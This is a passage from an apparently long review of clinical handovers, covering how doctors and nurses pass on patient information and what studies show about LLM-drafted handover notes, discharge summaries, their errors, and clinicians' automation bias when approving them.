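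Mr Dalby could benefit from this kind of fresh look. Suppose his pulse quickens on the fourth day, and the ward doctor puts it down to pain and increases his painkillers. She has been busy since and still believes her explanation. At the evening handover, the night doctor asks whether Mr Dalby's pulse slowed once the pain was under control, and it did not. The night doctor has no more information than she does, but he has not already settled on an explanation.

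There is some evidence that people ask such questions in practice. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) describe 16 shift changes between engineers in NASA's mission control. The engineers asked 75 questions. Eight of these, or an average of one for every two handovers, were attempts to detect errors, such as asking whether a colleague knew something for sure. Patterson and colleagues do not report how many errors these questions uncovered. The intensive-care study in which fewer patients died when the night doctor was new to them offers some support too, but its result has other possible explanations.

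A fresh listener still needs some preparation, because a doctor who knows nothing about Mr Dalby cannot notice that the story conflicts with his results. Cohen and colleagues therefore favour giving the incoming doctor time to read the record first, so a good written summary helps the conversation. They also warn outgoing clinicians against telling too tidy a story. An account that justifies every decision tends to leave out the odd test result that did not fit, which may be the information the next doctor needs most.

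On this view, a mnemonic such as SBAR (ISBAR without the identification step) is not enough, because it organises what the sender says but gives the receiver nothing to do. Cohen and colleagues cite one emergency-department mnemonic that made staff's recall less accurate. However, they were writing before the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, which includes a step for the receiver, found fewer errors.

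### How mission control changes shifts

Patterson and colleagues studied handovers at mission control, Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre. They checked observers' notes for 21 ways of making a handover safer. In all four settings, the outgoing and incoming workers talked face to face, and the incoming worker could ask questions.

Nobody read information back during any observed handover, even in mission control. The controllers had other ways of catching mistakes, so this does not show that read-back is useless. Their shifts overlapped by an hour, so the outgoing controller could watch the incoming one work. Controllers also heard each other's briefings over the audio system and could object. A hospital doctor who leaves straight after handover has neither safeguard, so read-back and receiver synthesis probably matter more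 on the wards.

Everyone could also see when responsibility passed to the next worker. In nuclear plants and railway dispatch, the incoming worker took the outgoing worker's seat. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before a colleague had finished handing over. Hospitals rarely have a comparable signal. A trainee quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* estimated that nurses paged the wrong team for about a quarter of new admissions and transfers.

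These comparisons only suggest what hospitals might try. The observers had collected most of their notes for other purposes, and Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of the practices worked. A controller also takes over one system whose condition is shown on a screen, while a night doctor may take over twenty patients.

### What gets lost in speech

Much of the information in a handover can be lost when it is only spoken. Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007) tested this in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*. Doctors passed on information about 12 simulated patients through a chain of five handovers, using one of three methods. When the doctors only talked, 2.5% of the information was retained after the fifth handover. When they also took notes, 85.5% was retained, and with a printed sheet containing all the information, 99% was.

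The first figure looks worse than the loss at any single handover because losses accumulate. If each handover had lost the same proportion, doctors who only talked would have kept slightly less than half the information they received each time, and those who took notes would have kept about 97%. Losing half the facts about a patient at one change of shift would still be dangerous.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on memory but weak evidence on whether doctors should talk. It measured how many facts were preserved, and a sheet containing all the facts will preserve them. A doctor could score 99% without knowing which of the 12 patients to see first. Also, few real handovers depend on memory alone. *Handover patterns*, an observational study of intensive-care doctors, found that outgoing doctors used printed lists and their own notes, and incoming doctors often took notes.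 They averaged about three minutes per patient, although one handover took nine seconds.

Talking also helps only if the listener takes part. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of internal medicine residents in which the incoming doctor asked no questions in most handovers. Some of these doctors may already have known the patients. Others may not have wanted to challenge a senior colleague, which is how Osman and colleagues explained why receiver synthesis was rare in Sudan. The junior doctor taking over Mr Dalby's care may think it rude to ask a surgeon how happy she was with her own work, and so may not ask the question that would have helped most.

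Interruptions make this worse, because a speaker who stops to answer the phone may resume in the wrong place. Mayor and Bangerter (2015), in *Managing perturbations during handover meetings*, filmed nurses' handovers in two Swiss hospitals and found that the nurses themselves were the most frequent source of disturbance. Keeping out visitors and telephones would solve only part of the problem. Saleem and Kadi (2022), in *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*, found that 39% of the residents who answered the question were sometimes interrupted. Noise is harder to measure, but 84% of the ambulance clinicians in *Critcomms* had to repeat information at least sometimes. A listener who mishears a drug name as another plausible drug has no reason to ask for it to be repeated.

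### Which parts software could take over

Patterson and colleagues thought that automatic logs could supplement a conversation between people but not replace it, because the logs of the time could not pick out significant changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. LLMs have weakened that argument, since a hospital can now ask one to pick these out, although it may do so badly. The other arguments for conversation depend on which part of the conversation the software is supposed to replace.

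Unrecorded knowledge, such as the surgeon's worry, is the hardest part to replace. The software could warn that joins made in emergency surgery sometimes leak, but it would have to give the same warning about every such patient. Someone has to report that this surgeon had doubts about this join. She could dictate her doubts or say them near a microphone instead of telling a colleague face to face, but getting her to voice them at all is difficult, and she may be less willing if she knows they will go into a permanent record.

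Software might be able to do some of the questioning. Before the surgeon signs her operation note, a program could ask how satisfied she was with the join and what would make her want to look again. It could ask after every bowel operation, at any hour, and no junior doctor would need the courage to do it. The idea is not new. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* set out two formal models of how speakers establish that they have understood each other, with collaborative software in mind. But asking a standard question is much easier than noticing that a particular account doesn't make sense. Surgeons may also learn to click "no concerns" without thinking.

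If a program restates the plan and the surgeon approves it, she has checked the program's version, which the night doctor may still misunderstand when he reads it. To serve the purpose of receiver synthesis, the software would have to ask the night doctor for his own account of the plan, compare it with the surgeon's, and show them both any differences. That would be useful when the two cannot meet, but it would take him about as long as talking to her.

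Software can record who has accepted responsibility for a patient and display the name to everyone, much as the seat does in a control room. One of the trainees quoted earlier suggested an electronic order that the new team must submit to show that it has taken over. This would probably reduce wrong calls, but a clinician would still have to accept the patient, because a program cannot examine Mr Dalby's abdomen at three in the morning and, as the law now stands, cannot be held responsible for what happens to him.

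One compromise is to reserve conversation for complicated patients and send documents about the rest. Doctors interviewed for *User Requirements and Conceptual Design for an Electronic Data Platform* wanted something similar. For certain complicated transfers between hospitals, they found that talking to the sending doctor helped them make sense of the data already in the record. Six of the 53 studies that Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues reviewed covered tools that let staff hand over by text or video without meeting. The risk is that staff will misjudge which patients are complicated. Anyone who sorted patients by their records could easily decide that Mr Dalby doesn't need a conversation.

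### An AI system that listens to practice handovers

Ambient AI runs in the background of a conversation and writes notes from it, which could preserve things a doctor says aloud but never types. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) built such a system to teach trainees at the University of California, Los Angeles, how to hand patients over from theatre to intensive care (*Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*).

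In interviews, four clinicians who teach handover complained that trainees skipped parts of the checklist under pressure, and that feedback was only opinion because nobody had a record of what the trainees had said. The resulting system transcribed the conversation and used a Google LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the transcript under 38 checklist items. It then listed any item left blank as not discussed.

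To test it, two clinicians read five invented cases aloud. All five of the system's notes contained errors, 18 in total:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 7 | The speaker said phenylephrine, but the note recorded ephedrine, a different drug |
| Omission | 5 | The speakers discussed blood loss, but the note left it out |
| Right information, wrong place | 3 | Blood loss appeared under another checklist item |
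| Unsupported addition | 3 | "Minimal" blood loss became "minimal (~50 mL)" |

The omissions are awkward for a teaching tool, because the system could wrongly tell a trainee that he had left something out. The invented 50 mL is more worrying for clinical use, since a precise number looks like a measurement. Five scripted cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and commercial products may do better or worse.

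Twenty medical students and first-year residents then worked in pairs. Each pair gave one handover with a paper checklist and one with the AI system, in random order. The trainees found the two about equally demanding. They rated the paper checklist as more usable, at 81.4 out of 100 compared with 74.3, a difference that could be due to chance. (The article's text gives the difference as 2.9 points, but its own averages make it 7.1.)

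The experiment could not show whether the system reduced omissions. The trainees knew little about surgery and kept close to their scripts, so most handovers were fairly complete anyway. They found the transcript useful, and one trainee realised from it that they had skipped things. Seeing the system's mistakes also made some of them more cautious. On average, they rated their ability to tell accurate information from inaccurate at 3.8 out of 5, but nobody tested it.

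The system also changed the conversations it recorded. One trainee said their team spoke more formally because the AI was "picking up everything". A teacher feared that trainees who knew about the recording would avoid questions that might sound stupid. If that happened on a real ward, the conversation would be worse even though the hospital had a better record of it. The software also had trouble with one trainee's foreign accent and often transcribed her medical terms wrongly, so staff with accents might have to spend more time correcting it.

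For Mr Dalby, such a system could record the surgeon's worry once she had voiced it, and could flag that nobody had mentioned his allergy. It could flag that nobody had asked about the join only if the checklist had an item for the surgeon's concerns, and a paper checklist could include the same item.

The Los Angeles study included no patients. Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover*, describe most uses of AI in handover as concepts or pilots that lack robust experimental testing. Neither they nor Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, whose search ended in January 2024, report a trial that compared AI-mediated handover with human conversation and measured patient outcomes. A fair trial would need to give both groups equally good written summaries. Otherwise, researchers could credit the conversation with a difference that came from a better document.

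## How AI drafts handover documents and what the drafts get wrong

An LLM could draft two quite different kinds of document about Mr Dalby. At the end of each shift, it could write a handover for the nurse or doctor who will look after him next. When he goes home, it could write the discharge summary for his general practitioner.

The incoming nurse reads a shift handover almost at once, can look at Mr Dalby, and can often question the colleague who is leaving. Her main risk is a draft that is a few hours out of date. The general practitioner may read the discharge summary a week later with nobody to ask, and may rely on it for months, so a diagnosis or medicine missing from the summary does more harm. Researchers have mostly counted errors in discharge summaries, so their results apply only loosely to shift handovers.

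### From the nurse's click to the confirm button

In October 2024, three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University began using an LLM to draft nurses' shift handovers (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). The nurses typically write handovers for five to seven patients per shift. Before the LLM, they gathered the facts from several record systems and typed them up.

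The nurse now selects a patient and clicks a handover button. The hospital's nursing software requests data from the separate systems for laboratory results, radiology, operations, blood products, consultations and so on. It sends each set of data to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt written for that section of the document. The laboratory prompt asks for results from the past 48 hours, with abnormal values marked high or low. The radiology prompt asks for a summary, in Mandarin, of important findings from the past 24 hours. The software assembles the answers into one draft. The draft becomes the handover document only after the nurse, as the human in the loop, reads it, changes what she wants and clicks "Confirm".

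The prompts determine what the next nurse will see. The culture prompt would work well for Mr Dalby because it covers the past six days and includes whether each result is complete or pending. The operations prompt covers the procedure, start and end times, blood loss and type of anaesthetic, but not the surgeon's worry about the join. It also covers only the past 48 hours, so on the fourth day, when his pulse quickens, that section would state that no surgical records were available. The paragraph on why he was admitted might still mention the operation.

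Besides summarising, the system's LLM now proposes recommendations, including priorities, monitoring and preventive measures. Nurses used to type these into a blank field. This makes it an L2 system on the scale that Ye and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues instructed the LLM to avoid assumptions and inferences in every section, but it can hardly recommend care without making any.

### What the Taipei logs can show

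In September 2024, nurses averaged between 3.45 and 4.32 minutes per document, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December, they averaged between 1.17 and 2.54 minutes. Using a statistical model, Chen and colleagues estimated that nurses saved 63 seconds per document, or about six minutes per shift for a nurse with six patients. The raw averages suggest a saving closer to two minutes per document. The model adjusted only for hospital and shift, which should not have halved the difference, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap.

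The hospitals' estimate of 474 to 981 nursing hours saved per month is also doubtful and may be too low. Chen and colleagues multiplied the time saved per document by the number of patients admitted, although each patient needs a new document every shift. Saving even 63 seconds on each of the roughly 107,000 documents in October would total nearly 1,900 hours. The LLM cost about two US cents per document.

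The comparison uses only one month from before the change, and no hospital went without the system, so September may have been unusually slow or nurses may have been getting faster anyway. The times were also measured from the first click to the confirmation, so the earlier ones include some interruptions for bedside care. Still, the drop was large in all three hospitals and lasted three months, so the drafts probably saved time.

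The article's figures for how long nurses spent checking the drafts are less believable. It splits each total into the LLM's writing time and the nurse's review time, and the LLM's share is about 13% for every hospital, shift and month. That share should vary, because the LLM's writing time doesn't depend on how fast the nurse reads. One figure was probably calculated from the other, in which case the actual review time is unknown.

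Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts before confirming them, but these counts also have a problem. At Shuang Ho Hospital, the number of revised documents is identical in October and November for all three shifts (9,717, 11,886 and 11,884), although the number of documents written changed. Somebody probably copied one month's figures into the other.

Even an accurate revision rate would not show how many drafts contained errors, because Chen and colleagues did not record what the nurses changed. A nurse might have corrected a wrong result or just added that the patient's daughter will visit at six. At Wan Fang Hospital, overnight nurses revised about 81% of drafts in October but spent an average of only 70 seconds on each document, so many of their changes must have been small. An unchanged draft may have been accurate, or the nurse may have missed its errors.

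### A hospital stay summarised overnight

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes MedAgentBrief, a system that Stanford researchers built to draft the part of the discharge summary that recounts what happened in hospital. An LLM writes a first version from the admission note and the last progress note. It then reads the other progress notes in date order, adds what seems important from each, and tags every new statement with the note it came from. In a final pass, it looks for claims that the notes don't support, and the tags become links that the doctor can follow.

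Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 doctors. Each morning, the doctors received the night's drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. The system wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and doctors used some of its text in 57% of the final summaries.

Doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported an omission in 25, an inaccuracy in 20 and a fabrication in two. They judged that, without editing, 88 drafts would have had no potential for harm, one would probably have caused moderate harm and none would have caused severe harm. That leaves 11 with a potential for mild harm. Stanford's article gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.

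In the draft with the highest rating for harm, the LLM wrote that the patient stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones. It left out that the patient had completed nine days of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Each statement in the draft was true, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk.

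These ratings are encouraging but do not rule out rare harm. If 100 randomly chosen drafts include no severe case, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about a dozen of the pilot's 384 discharges. The sample was also not random, and it included few of the drafts that doctors did not use. There were 165 of these, but only 12 were among the 100 rated. If doctors left the worst drafts unused, the ratings make the system look safer than it was.

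The drafts saved little time. Five of the seven doctors with earlier data spent less time per summary, by up to 2.9 minutes, and the other two spent more. The overall change could be due to chance. The doctors felt they had saved much more, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that nearly a third estimated over 15 minutes per summary. Their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 out of 4, although it rose for two of the ten who answered. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, but the pilot had no comparison group to show whether the drafts caused the drop. Stanford turned the system off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its records supplier.

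### Why facts go missing

Some of the events missing from the summaries at Stanford happened after the LLM had written its overnight draft, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Many of the omissions had little to do with how well the LLM could write. Suppose Mr Dalby's consultant stops one of his blood-pressure tablets on the morning he goes home. The draft dates from midnight, so it still lists the tablet. The doctor who edits the draft must remember what has changed since, because the text doesn't show it.

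The drafts also left out laboratory and pathology data that doctors had not copied into their notes, because MedAgentBrief read only the notes. If a pathologist found a small cancer in the section of bowel that Mr Dalby's surgeon removed, the report would go into the pathology system. A draft based on notes would leave out the cancer unless a doctor had written about it. This omission is dangerous because the draft would look complete and every statement in it would have a source.

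A better LLM would not solve either problem. Hospitals can reduce both by generating the draft when the clinician asks for it and by connecting it to more record systems, as the Taipei hospitals did. But connecting more systems brings in more data, and someone must decide how much to include. Time limits such as Taipei's 48 hours keep the document short but exclude older facts that still matter.

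The remaining omissions came from the LLM's choice of what to include. According to the Stanford researchers quoted by TechTarget, drafts tended to leave out plans for stable long-term conditions, fail to convey doubts about the diagnosis, or mention something without enough emphasis. Leaving out doubts matters most at a handover. If the entry in Mr Dalby's notes about his faster pulse reads "probably pain, but a leak is possible", the draft might include only "pain".

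AI drafts can also prevent omissions. April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found them most helpful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but was important for the patient's regular doctor to know. A tired doctor who first meets a patient on the last day may not read the note that mentions it.

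### AI drafts beside doctors' own

An AI draft with errors may still be as good as a doctor's. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which ordinary discharge reports were often incomplete or late. To judge AI drafts fairly, researchers have to show reviewers both the AI's version and the doctor's without saying which is which.

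*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by doctors and by a large language model for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Practical Reviews, a digest of medical research, identifies the model as ChatGPT-4, which worked from the daily progress notes. Two senior doctors from a panel of 22 reviewed each summary. The reviewers liked the two versions about equally, but found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per doctor's summary. The AI summaries were more concise but less comprehensive.

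Individual AI errors were about as harmful as doctors' errors. On a scale from 0 to 7, where 4 means a potential for permanent harm, AI errors averaged 1.35 and doctors' errors 1.34. Six AI errors and five doctors' errors scored 4 or more. An AI summary as a whole still had more potential for harm than a doctor's (0.84 compared with 0.36), presumably because it contained more errors.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study at New York University (NYU), compared summaries written by an LLM with summaries written by doctors, after both had been edited. The LLM tool came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records that also employed one of the authors. Ten residents read each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve a summary, without knowing whether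 an LLM or a doctor had written it.

The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average doctor's summary. To calculate this, Small and colleagues counted the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the original into the edited version, and divided it by the length of the longer version. They conclude that the AI summaries were better to begin with. The residents may instead have left fluent text alone because it looked finished.

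Senior doctors then compared the edited pairs and found the AI versions more complete. But on accuracy, they preferred the doctor's version in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. The accuracy comparison covered wrong facts as well as fabrications, so it does not measure how often the LLM invented something.

The two studies reached different results on completeness, probably because the drafts were written to different instructions. The NYU drafts were about a quarter longer than the doctors' summaries, and the team had spent six weeks refining a prompt that required a full account. The NYU doctors also wrote their summaries as a running note, adding to it each day, and were supposed to tidy it before discharge, but many may not have done so. Completeness depends at least partly on the length and content that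 a hospital asks for.

A Dutch academic hospital made a larger comparison in 2025, with 292 pairs of summaries from several departments. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in only 85.3%. They rejected nine AI summaries outright, so comparing average scores can miss the few documents that a clinician would refuse to sign.

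The closest comparison to Mr Dalby's journey comes from Children's Health in Dallas, where an LLM rewrites surgeons' notes for the nurses who receive children in intensive care. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports a conference presentation by two nurse leaders on their review of 117 postoperative summaries. Nurses rated the AI versions higher on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness and usefulness. The exceptions were accuracy and being up to date, arguably the two qualities that matter most in the first hour after an operation.

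The Dallas system replaced surgeons' abbreviations with plain English. This helps nurses who don't know an abbreviation, but the LLM's expansion is a guess at what the surgeon meant. One presenter said some passages made nurses stop and question whether the surgeon had really intended what was written. The conference talk gave too little detail to judge how large the differences were or how the nurses made their ratings.

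| Hospital | Document | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Discharge summary, unedited | Doctors better | More errors in AI summaries |
| NYU | Discharge summary, after three minutes' editing | AI better | Doctors slightly better |
| Dutch academic hospital | Discharge summary | Doctors better | No significant difference |
| Children's Health, Dallas | Summary for intensive-care nurses after surgery | AI better | AI "not always accurate" |

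An earlier study of handovers from the emergency department to the wards, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small version of Llama 2 that could process only a few pages at once, so a second program first chose which sentences to give it. Three emergency doctors rated 50 AI notes below doctor-written notes on usefulness (4.04 compared with 4.36 out of 5) and safety (4.06 compared with 4.50). The same three doctors had helped prepare the system's training data. Hartman also has a commercial interest. The journalist Greg Freeman identifies him as chief executive and co-founder of Abstractive Health, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations.

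One of its findings that still applies is that automatic scoring programs ranked the AI notes above the doctors' notes, while human reviewers ranked the doctors' notes higher. Hartman and colleagues explain that these programs give higher scores to text that stays close to the records, while doctors write more briefly and add things they know that aren't in the records. A hospital that tested its drafts only with such programs would mark down the surgeon's note for including her worry.

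### How wrong facts get in

Outright fabrication seems to be the rarest fault in recent drafts, but it can be hard to spot. In the Taipei team's tests, the LLM sometimes gave an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record. Chen and colleagues tightened the prompts and required nurses to check the drafts, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the LLM for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. Displaying recorded values directly is a sensible general rule, since ordinary software can copy a temperature without the risk of inventing one.

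Mistakes about time are common. The Epic tool that NYU tested worked in stages. It summarised each note, combined those summaries into one for each day, described the differences between days, and wrote the whole account from these pieces. Small and colleagues attribute frequent errors in the order of events to this repeated summarising. If a note reads "started antibiotics yesterday" and the first summary drops "yesterday", no later step can restore the date. The tool worked this way because the GPT-4 models of 2023 could not process all the notes from a hospital stay at once. Newer models can, so this cause should matter less.

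Dates can still go wrong in other ways. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI summaries in 150 comparisons. They gave the lowest score for correctness 17 times, and 14 of those ratings went to cases "initially interpreted" as errors in the number of days since the operation, so some may not have been real mistakes. The day matters for Mr Dalby because a fast pulse on the fourth day after bowel surgery suggests different causes from one on the first.

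An LLM can also connect true facts wrongly. Hartman and colleagues called this faulty logic, and about 7% of their reviewers' ratings gave it the second most serious safety score. Fabrications accounted for only five of the 150 ratings with any safety concern, and all five were mild. The study used an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. But the Stanford case of the oral antibiotics is similar, because the reader is led to connect two true statements wrongly.

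Finally, a draft can repeat an error that was already in the notes. Small and colleagues mention that doctors often copy old passages forward without editing them. MedAgentBrief's last step checks whether the notes support each claim, so it would pass a mistake that a doctor made on the first day and colleagues kept copying. Links to the source have the same limit. If Mr Dalby's draft describes his operation as routine, a doctor who follows the link will find the same description in the operation note.

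### Document quality and patient safety

None of these studies counted injuries to patients. The harm scores from Stanford and UCSF are doctors' opinions about what an error might have caused, and the Taipei logs cover only time and editing. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* acknowledges that it did not measure whether patients understood their instructions, took their medicines or returned to hospital. A better document may lead to safer care, but at three of the nine hospitals that adopted I-PASS, handovers improved without a fall in errors.

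Developers sometimes write as if better handover documents were certain to make care safer. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, built an LLM tool for doctors' shift handovers in a heart and lung intensive-care unit, and lists fewer communication errors among its potential benefits. The tool summarises the day's events and plans and sends the summary to the incoming doctor. DIHI doesn't mention the outgoing doctor approving the summary first. If no approval is required, the arrangement is looser than the one in Taipei.

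DIHI reports that 98.4% of outputs passed manual checks of their facts. The 8,924 outputs cover 23 measures for each of 97 cases, run four times, so the pass rate applies to single measures and not to whole summaries. If all 23 measures were factual and failures were independent, about three summaries in ten would contain an error. The real proportion could be much lower, because some of the measures concerned format. DIHI gives no figures for patient outcomes.

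A randomised trial could show whether the drafts save time. The University of Pennsylvania plans to assign about 90 hospital doctors in its *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)* either to write handovers as usual or to have a button that drafts them. These handovers come at the end of at least five consecutive days on duty, so they fall somewhere between a nightly handover and a discharge summary. In February 2026, the trial's registry record listed it as still enrolling, with no results.

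SHIFT's main outcome is how many minutes doctors spend writing. It will also measure their workload and exhaustion, and the doctors who take over will rate the handovers they receive. Those ratings are useful because these doctors depend on the document, but they may be too generous, as the Chicago interns' were. The registered outcomes do not include medical errors, readmissions or deaths, so even a clear success would leave the effect on patients unknown.

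## How well clinicians catch errors in what they approve

An error in an AI draft reaches the next team only if the clinician who signs the draft leaves it in. Suppose an LLM drafts Mr Dalby's transfer summary and writes that his blood culture was negative, when the laboratory has reported only that nothing grew in the first 24 hours. Bacteria could still appear tomorrow.

The doctor who reviews the summary must first notice that the sentence may be wrong, even though it is plausible and she would like it to be true. She must then find the laboratory report and judge the discrepancy, which requires knowing that an early result is provisional. Finally, she must correct the sentence and anything that depends on it, such as a plan to stop the antibiotics. If she managed each of the four steps nine times out of ten, she would correct only about two thirds of the errors.

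Noticing an error is the hardest step to support, because a clinician has no reason to open the laboratory system until she doubts the sentence she is approving. Checking also takes effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

If an AI-drafted summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, it may contain no incorrect statement for the doctor to catch. She can notice the omission only by comparing the draft with what she expects it to contain. A doctor who has looked after the patient for a week probably knows what to expect, but one who met him that morning may not.

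*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM checkers that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Each test used two versions of a note, identical except that one contained an error, so a checker that guessed would rate the flawed version lower 50% of the time. The checkers rated it lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

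Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the checker nothing specific to look for. They got better results by having an LLM list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the notes without any.

People may not be worse at catching omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues point out that doctors caught both about equally often in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). However, the doctors caught few errors of either kind, and the experiment included only four flawed documents, too few to settle the question.

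Other evidence suggests that people miss what software does not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

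Omissions are also hard to judge, because a concise note has to leave something out. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial products, found a far smaller share after a strict second check of each suspected error. That check confirmed only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. Some of the rejected omissions were presumably facts that one reader wanted in the note and another did not.

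### Rare errors and tired readers

Of the 100 Stanford drafts that doctors rated, two contained a fabrication. At that rate, a doctor who signs ten summaries a week would get one with a fabrication about every five weeks. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and reading drafts for errors is probably similar. A more accurate LLM's remaining errors might therefore be harder to catch.

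Fatigue and haste make errors harder to catch. Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads, all of which are normal at the end of a shift. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found automation bias is more common under time pressure. A doctor with five minutes left and four summaries to sign is unlikely to look up a blood culture that the draft describes as negative.

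### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

The experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closest to the task of approving a handover document. Twenty primary-care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two thirds of the flawed ones. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of these physicians sent at least one flawed reply. Three quarters still considered the drafts safe to use.

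Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the error in each flawed reply, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent that reply unedited. So at least four physicians per flawed reply changed something and still left the error in place. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. Counting edits would therefore overstate how many physicians reviewed the replies carefully.

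This simulation had few physicians and only four errors, so the catch rate of one third is imprecise. Replies to patients are also shorter than transfer summaries, which should make errors easier to find in them.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Other experiments tested whether doctors reject wrong advice, which is closer to approving a recommendation than approving a document. Doctors were accepting wrong advice from computers before LLMs existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drug treatment.

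The best-known experiment is a mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, before LLMs were common in hospitals. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested categories, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

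*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial, for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

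The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If it did not lower scores in the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it was wrong. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians did so, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

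In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from AI errors. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Clinical experience seems to protect people better, though not reliably. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of invented breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right management 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one, while advanced residents' results barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The advanced residents also lost nearly all confidence in the wrong estimates, whereas the early-stage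 residents still trusted them moderately. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and subtler errors might have misled the advanced residents too. The early-stage residents' results matter for handovers because junior doctors write most of the transfer and discharge summaries in many hospitals.

Clinicians also defer to people this way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under either label. A consultant may read a trusted junior's summary no more critically than an AI draft before signing it.

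### When the wrong answer has a citation

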